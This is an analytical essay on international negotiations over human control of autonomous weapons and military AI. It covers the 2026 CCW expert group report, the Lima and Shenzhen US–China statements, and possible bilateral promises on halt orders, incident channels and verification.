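| Central phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | "Control and human judgment" |
| What it is for | Compliance with international law, in particular humanitarian law | The same | Compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict |
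| How people exercise control | Not specified | Directly or indirectly, provided they determine that the use will comply | Directly or indirectly |
| Status of the measures | States "should ensure" judgement and control through them | A list of examples, without "should" | Measures that "can support" compliance, in the American description |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Listed | Listed | Unclear |
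| Limit on number of engagements | Listed | Deleted | Unclear |
| Defined perimeter, military objects only | Listed | Already removed | Unclear |
| Changes to mission parameters | No significant change by the system without human intervention | No substantial change unless a person makes or authorises it | Missing, according to France |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Included | Missing, according to Panama |

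The Americans obtained at least two of their requests, the word "control" without a qualifier and the reference to law applicable in armed conflict. Britain, India and South Korea, among others, had supported the second. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report contains a "requirement" of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law, and the American delegate spoke of their "necessity" for compliance. The report thus seems to present control and judgment as a necessary means of complying with the law, which is close to what Egypt proposed in March, although the report's elements are not binding.

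It is harder to establish which practical limits survived. Before the report's adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements. Italy said afterwards that the adopted report contains measures that "concretely translate" judgment and control. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying them. Both statements can be true if the group kept the more general measures and dropped the more detailed ones.

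The limit on the number of engagements had met opposition before the last night. Egypt called it one of the few "quantifiable and verifiable" safeguards in the text. Czechia answered that a weapon facing many incoming threats may have to fire at all of them within a very short time, and that the number alone is a poor guide to whether its use is lawful. Italy feared that the limit would lead states to field more systems. The dispute matters little for the farmland munition, which destroys itself on its first target, but it matters for a drone that carries several missiles, because each shot takes the drone further from the situation that the commander assessed.

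The group may have cut the clause on mission parameters in the final hours before the adoption, or kept it without a limit on a system's changes to its own parameters. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a subparagraph on autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The next week, France listed limits on such changes among the elements that were absent.

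Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It didn't name them, but its complaint fits the press account that American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed on the last day. France and the United States both listed the legal review of modified weapons as unfinished, although the December draft had a provision on it. That gap directly affects control because a software update can change what a munition attacks even if the commander's orders stay the same.

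### One phrase, several meanings

Before the adoption, Türkiye put on record its interpretation that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and that "must" in the text only reflects obligations a state already has. Three days earlier, the Turkish delegate had said that her country fully agreed on the practical value of human control "as a matter of policy".

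Other delegations described the agreement in their own terms the following week. The United States said the group had explained how control and judgment relate to each other and to measures that can support compliance. France said the report reaffirms that people exercise control over autonomous systems. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Italy returned to the earlier word order, "human judgment and control". The word order alone is weak evidence, because the transcript is automatic and some delegates spoke through interpreters.

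The arguments from the final session are better evidence of disagreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the United States both denied that the text sets a new rule. The Red Cross held that existing law obliges users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, so every listed measure is required, even if the details vary from case to case. The United States also relied on existing law but doubted that all the measures are always necessary. Delegations that agree a text merely restates the law may therefore still disagree about what that law requires.

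The readings differ sharply on the farmland munition, which has a timer and a fixed search area but no radio. At 14:35, scouts report that farm trucks are arriving. On the American reading, the commander judged the attack in good faith at 14:00, and the timer and the boundary are controls that give effect to her judgment. On Austria's reading, one advance approval is not enough when circumstances can change. The Red Cross would ask whether she could still limit the munition's effects over that area for a whole hour. Austria and the United States nevertheless joined the consensus on "control and human judgment".

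China's statement at the preparatory meeting was only a few sentences long and mentioned neither control nor judgment. It welcomed the report, praised the chair and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. On constant control, China's earlier requests put it closer to the American reading than to the Austrian one. But the statement doesn't show whether China thinks a timer counts as control, or whether it still expects people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, as it wrote in 2022.

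### The November mandate

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus on further work. The conference opened on 16 November with a video message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who urged governments to move towards negotiating a binding instrument, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). It ended early on Saturday 21 November.

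The talks ended with a two-year mandate for the group of experts to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the group may also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which only required the group to formulate elements. But governments have not promised a treaty, and the work could produce a political declaration instead.

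Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. She said the path to one was "still open". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The September statements indicate which governments probably resisted a treaty mandate, though Anews does not name them. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussions. Türkiye said the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument. India wanted the group to continue its deliberations and compare how states apply the agreed elements. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time and subgroups on legal and technical questions, but did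 not ask for a treaty.

According to the United Nations transcript, Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama called for negotiations, and Brazil, speaking for 39 parties, had said on 31 August that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating. China did not openly take a side but supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention, which could mean a treaty or something less. Because any one party can block a decision, the outcome is weak evidence of how many governments would have accepted a treaty mandate.

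### Why votes on a treaty are a poor guide to views on control

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, and supporters of negotiations have won easily there. In 2025 the United States voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons and China abstained. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The vote took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews.

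China was not among the five, but neither news report gives its vote. It may have voted in favour, abstained or not taken part. It abstained in 2025, so another abstention would be the least surprising, but that is a guess.

These votes show whether a government wants negotiations, not how much control it thinks people should have over a weapon. The United States opposes the resolution, yet it binds its own military to a human-judgment standard and argued in detail in Geneva about what control involves. Türkiye endorses human control as policy but does not want it in a treaty.

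China, by contrast, asked for a binding protocol as early as 2016, but the ban it proposes would cover almost no real weapons, and the changes it requested in the last session would have loosened the control measures. A government may support a treaty because it expects to have few obligations under it, or oppose one because it expects to have to comply or doubts that its rivals would.

A state can vote against an Assembly resolution partly because it opposes the Assembly's involvement. Russia considers it counterproductive to discuss these weapons anywhere but in the CCW, and South Africa, which wants a treaty, also warned against moving the talks elsewhere.

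Governments can also negotiate a rule's content separately from its legal form. Switzerland still wants a binding instrument within the CCW, but it told the preparatory meeting that it was open to combining legally and politically binding parts. A government that rejects a treaty duty of human control could then still accept detailed measures on deactivation, time limits or software changes as political commitments.

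## What the two governments could jointly promise

The United States and China have described human control over weapons in the same words once, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

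Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House released *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a formal readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and about three and a half hours later published a longer text by a spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

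All three English texts contain the same 13 words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but the surrounding wording differs.

| Account | What the presidents did | Sentence on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "Affirmed" the need | Develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" |
| Chinese readout, 08:28 | "Stressed" the need | None |
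| Chinese spokesperson, 12:04 | "Affirmed" the need | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" when developing it |

China used both verbs in one morning, so the choice between them probably means little. The absence of the sentence on military AI from the formal readout matters more, because other officials are most likely to quote that version. A government can also have a prudent "attitude" without changing the "manner" in which it develops anything, though this difference may only reflect a translator's choice.

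The shared clause doesn't mention AI, and only the surrounding sentences connect it to AI. Read alone, it would also rule out an old-fashioned device that launched missiles whenever its sensors detected explosions. The word "maintain" implies that people already have control, so neither government had to change anything. The presidents affirmed a need, which is slightly weaker than promising each other that they would meet it.

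### Why the nuclear sentence was possible

The clause covers one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, which only a few people at the top of each government can make. The two presidents gave up almost nothing by agreeing to it, because they were keeping a power they already had. By contrast, a navy that promised to have a person approve every shot from a ship's defensive gun might lose the ship. The nuclear promise would be a real sacrifice only for a government that feared a first strike could kill its leaders and wanted a system that would retaliate automatically.

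Even so, China was slow to agree. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said Washington would welcome such a pledge from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. In September, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, China declined to back a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" under which humans make the key decisions on nuclear use, according to *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), an AFP story in Fortune. Two months later, after months of reported resistance, Xi agreed to the clause in Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

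The Seoul blueprint dealt with military AI generally, so China's refusal to endorse it doesn't show that China objected to the nuclear part. Beijing may have preferred to make the pledge directly to Washington, in one sentence, at a meeting of presidents. If so, other short bilateral statements may be easier for Beijing to accept than long multilateral ones.

### What a human decision leaves out

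The Lima clause does not mention the software that warns leaders of an attack or advises them on how to respond. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is 1 in a million, and early-warning software detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. With these invented figures, an alarm on an ordinary day has only about a 9% chance of signaling a real attack.

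A president who knew this would look for other evidence before acting. A president who had heard only that the software is wrong once in three centuries might not, especially with ten minutes to decide. Both decisions would comply with the Lima clause because a human would make them.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of essays from Tsinghua's security centre. In it, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that AI's role in strategic decisions goes beyond "controlling the button", because militaries embed it at many points in large systems of people and machines. He also worries about AI that helps one side find the other's nuclear forces. If the weaker side doubts that its missiles would survive a first strike, it has a reason to use them early, and human control over the launch does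 not remove that reason.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, partly because AI may have benefits there. Sun suggests the two sides break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and look for red lines that both can accept. For early warning, one such line might be that no alert reaches a president on evidence from a single AI system alone. That would address the 9% problem, provided the other source of evidence didn't rely on the same sensors.

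### From Lima to Shenzhen

The Trump administration does not appear to have repeated the Lima clause in public, but it has claimed a broader agreement. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

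These formulas would have very different effects. A rule about "any military decisions" would cover the farmland munition's choice of vehicle, although the commander who approved the search area could claim that her approval counted as human involvement. A rule about "major military actions" would probably not cover a strike on one truck. A rule about launching operations would forbid almost nothing, because hardly any general would start a major operation with no human involved.

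China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is China's usual phrase, and it applies to AI in general rather than to military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but the White House did not respond to a request for further comment, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) in The Epoch Times. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after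 the meeting.

Shenzhen is therefore a weaker precedent than Lima, although its subject is broader. A nuclear launch would certainly count as a major military action, so Bessent's wording would largely include the Lima clause if Beijing confirmed it.

### The official dialogue

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, called the talks "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared in the institution's podcast *From Geneva* (2026). The delegations had arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they might achieve. When Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart an official dialogue, Hass advised both sides to settle the agenda before meeting. He thought cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure were the most pressing subjects.

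The new dialogue began in September, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a further round in November and on a channel for AI-related incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's report of the agreement used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

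Neither government appears to have announced a separate November round. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state news report, carried remarks in which Bessent still described the exchanges as expected and said the two countries were setting up the incident channel. Officials may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen eight days later as the promised exchange.

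It is also unclear how far the dialogue covers military AI. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That could include weapons, but he probably meant the large commercial models. Much of the public comment on the dialogue has come from him and a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry. If economic officials agreed on a principle, naval officers would still have to apply it to weapons such as drone boats.

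### Repeating the Geneva phrase

The easiest promise would be to repeat in a bilateral statement the position both governments accepted in Geneva in September that lawful use of lethal autonomous weapons needs "control and human judgment". Neither would have to change any weapon or order. China has not joined the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, so the statement would at least give the two governments a common text outside the CCW.

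Both governments would still need to adjust the wording somewhat. In Geneva, Washington resisted treating the phrase as a legal standard, so it would want the statement to be plainly political. Beijing would have to put "judgment" into a bilateral text, although it prefers "human control" in its own papers. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported, but a short statement with one other government need not count as such regulation.

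An agreed Chinese version might be the most useful result. The two governments would have to decide which Chinese word corresponds to "judgment", and whether "control" means *kekong* in the Tsinghua experts' broad sense. Until now each side's experts have defined these terms in separate lists.

Outsiders could check whether both governments published the same words and whether their diplomats kept using them, but not whether either military had changed anything. The phrase would also not settle whether the farmland munition complies. The United States would accept its one-hour timer as a form of control, while China's view of the timer is unknown. The two governments could make the statement more informative by attaching a few worked cases and recording whether they think each one complies. Other governments would learn more from even a recorded disagreement about the timer than from the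 phrase alone.

### Promising that people can halt certain weapons

A promise that humans could stop a weapon after activating it would restrict the militaries more. China's description of acceptable weapons and the American rule for operator-supervised ones partly support such a promise. But in Geneva both delegations wanted wide discretion over measures of this kind, so a promise covering all autonomous weapons would probably either fail or include so many exceptions that it meant little.

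The two governments could more realistically name a few weapons that stay in contact with their operators anyway. Armed uncrewed ships are a good example because they patrol for days, often near the other side's ships, and an accidental shot from one could start a war. Anti-ship missiles and defensive guns would be poor candidates because operators rarely have time to stop them.

The promise would need to define several things:

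- which vessels it covers, for example armed uncrewed ships above a certain length
- how quickly a halt order must take effect
- what the ship does when it loses contact, such as starting no new attack until the link returns
- whether the promise applies in wartime or only in peacetime and crises

Limiting the promise to peacetime and crises would remove much of the military objection. Jamming is less common then, and a navy is less likely to lose a battle because one of its ships held fire after losing contact. An accidental attack would also do the most political damage in these periods, because the two countries would not yet be at war.

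The United States would have to require an override for weapons that may currently go without one. The Senate committee's draft defence bill, which would require that people can intervene or stop autonomous weapons, would meet most of this requirement if Congress passed it. China would have to turn a description of acceptable weapons into an obligation and drop the words "as needed", which it proposed in Geneva.

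A navy could demonstrate the halt order to foreign observers, but this would show only that one ship could stop that day, not that the rest of the fleet could. The promise would still be useful after an incident, because a government that had promised to be able to halt its ships could not easily excuse a long attack as a machine error beyond its control. It would have to explain why nobody gave the order or why the order failed.

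### Extending the nuclear sentence

Sun proposes extending the Lima principle to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He doesn't list these systems, and he suggests that unofficial dialogues begin by defining them. He also wants other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle.

The best candidates for a further promise of human control are attacks that, like nuclear strikes, would probably need senior leaders' approval anyway. These might include attacks that destroy early-warning satellites, cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, and long-range missile strikes on nuclear forces. Missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead are an especially strong case, because the Lima clause covers only the decision to use the nuclear version, and a country that detects a launch may not know which warhead is coming.

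A promise that a leader will decide on each launch would have to exclude defensive systems. An interceptor that defends a city may need to launch within a minute or two, and waiting for a leader's decision would make it useless.

Existing texts give this idea some support. China's 2021 paper requires human control over "relevant weapon systems", and Bessent's "major military actions" would cover most of the list. But the American directive leaves out cyberspace capabilities, so Washington would need a separate order for them. China would have to discuss systems it seldom describes in public, and perhaps acknowledge some it has never announced. The extended promise would also reveal what each side considers vital, since governments have little reason to ask for special care over attacks they don't fear.

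An outsider could see whether the two governments published a list and compare it with public military doctrine. Checking who actually approves the use of an anti-satellite weapon would be much harder. The Lima clause was also hard to verify, but each leader had strong personal reasons to keep the decision. Those reasons are weaker for a cyberattack that a commander may regard as routine.

### Exchanging test methods and explaining incidents

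Of the four possible promises, this one requires the fewest changes in doctrine. The directive already requires realistic tests, and China's papers call for reliable weapons. Qi suggests that the two countries might "perhaps even, in the future" share some testing practices and safety information in a limited way.

The two governments could begin by sharing how they test military AI, without sharing the results. American testers might explain how they decide when a software update requires new tests, and Chinese testers might explain how they look for unexpected behaviour when several drones work together. Neither would have to disclose a weapon's error rate. Details of the tests are more sensitive, because a rival who learns which decoys fooled a munition knows which decoys to build. Sun, however, warns against rushing into technical cooperation on military matters and prefers to deepen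 principles that both sides already accept.

The incident channel has more immediate value. Qi wants officials to use it only to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", not to assign blame or settle the crisis. They would exchange a short standard message giving the time window, the sector affected, how confident they are about who caused the incident, any signs of deception, and what they have done to contain it.

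The most useful messages contain a claim that the other side can test with its own sensors. Suppose an armed uncrewed boat belonging to one navy fires at the other's patrol ship at 02:10. At 02:25 the boat's government reports over the channel that nobody ordered the shot, that the boat's satellite positioning may have been false since 01:50, and that it has recalled the four other boats in the area. The ship's captain can't check the explanation for the shot, but his radar will soon show whether the four boats have turned back.

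Dong Ting, another fellow at the Tsinghua centre, uses the hotline between Washington and Moscow to explain why time matters. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took almost twelve hours to arrive and be decoded. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and used it during the wars of 1967, 1971 and 1973. In Dong's account, the hotline gave leaders a few more hours before any irreversible step on several occasions, though it resolved no fundamental dispute. Dong wants similar delays for incidents involving AI-generated disinformation, but the argument applies equally to incidents involving a drone boat.

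A channel helps only if someone answers it. In its 2024 readout, the White House welcomed the "resumption" of high-level military communications, which the two countries had previously suspended. Either could suspend them again in a crisis, when they would matter most. The two governments could promise to answer within, say, 30 minutes and to hold a monthly test call. Each side could check for itself whether the other was keeping that promise. It is not public whether the channel announced in September covers military incidents. If it runs only between economic officials, a message sent at 02:25 may reach a defence ministry too late.

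### Why software and authority are hard to inspect

Arms control usually works best when inspectors can count physical objects. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and a government would need months to build a new one. Human control over an autonomous weapon, however, may depend on a setting that an engineer can change in seconds.

A drone might have one mode that requires an operator's approval before each attack and another that lets it attack without approval. It would look the same from the outside in both modes.

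| What the promise depends on | What a rival can see | What an inspection would add |
|---|---|---|
| How many drones are at a base | Most of them, by satellite | An exact count |
| A receiver for halt orders | Little | The receiver, but not whether the software obeys it |
| The setting that requires approval | Nothing | The setting on that drone on that day |
| Who may approve an attack | Nothing | Written orders, which a commander can change by radio |
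| Whether the operator thought before approving | Nothing | Perhaps how many seconds the approval took |

Inspectors could compare software without reading it. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint from a program, and even a small change in the program produces a different fingerprint. The two governments might agree on the fingerprint of an approved version and then check a sample of drones against it. If 40 drones in a fleet of 400 had the wrong software, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

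That is a good chance of detection, but only on the day of the visit. The army could load different software into all 400 drones the next morning. The same program might also contain both modes, in which case inspectors couldn't tell from the fingerprint which one soldiers use. And the inspecting side would want to study the approved version in detail before trusting it, which would show them how to defeat the drone.

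Operator authority raises a different difficulty, because very different arrangements can count as human approval. An order might require a major to approve every strike, but in battle a colonel could approve all strikes in an area for the next six hours. Even complete records might show only that a major approved each of 30 strikes in two seconds or less, and an investigator would have to infer that he wasn't really deciding anything.

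Records are still the most promising evidence after an incident. Each side could promise to keep tamper-proof logs from certain weapons and to share a few agreed entries if one of those weapons fired by mistake. The entries might show whether anyone ordered the shot and whether the operator tried to stop it. Governments would be reluctant to share even this much because the logs could reveal tactics.

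The lack of verification would affect the two governments differently. Congress, auditors and reporters sometimes expose American failures to follow the Pentagon's rules, as auditors did in their survey of AI projects. The PLA faces no comparable public scrutiny. Washington might therefore fear making a promise that outsiders could enforce only against the United States. Beijing could reply that the Pentagon can waive its own senior review and keep its findings about particular weapons secret.

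Sun also lists verification and the lack of strategic trust among the main obstacles. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The governments could likewise choose promises that serve each side's own interests, since a navy that has its own reasons to keep a halt order working needs less inspection than one that would gain by disabling it.

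### Vague words and their risks

Supporters of vague commitments can cite Lima, where one undefined clause ended months of resistance. Chinese experts now treat that clause as the foundation for further steps. Qi argues that the two countries should support basic principles on military AI even without complete benchmarks for applying them. In seven years of unofficial talks, Hass has also found progress "very jagged", with several fruitless meetings before a sudden advance. Agreeing on an early phrase can allow officials to keep meeting.

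The argument against vague wording is that officers have to act on terms that diplomats left undefined. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could rely on machine recommendations. He also thinks that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and that governments should work these out first.

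A vague promise can also make an accident look deliberate. Suppose an American captain has heard that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. If a Chinese drone boat fires at his ship, he may conclude that a person ordered the shot. But Beijing may have understood the agreement to cover only major operations and allowed the boat to fire in self-defense without a human order. Without the promise, the captain might have considered a malfunction first.

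This danger was small in Lima because both leaders already controlled nuclear use and meant much the same thing by control. It is greater with autonomous boats and munitions because practice differs and the two governments disagree about what counts as control. For these weapons, a vague principle seems worth having only if it comes with an incident channel that reaches the military, and preferably with some worked cases. The scenarios Liao wants would be a good source of these.

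Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they did agree on military AI in Shenzhen, they could at least use the Miami meeting to publish the agreement in matching English and Chinese texts. They would also have to specify in those texts which of Bessent's three versions China accepted.
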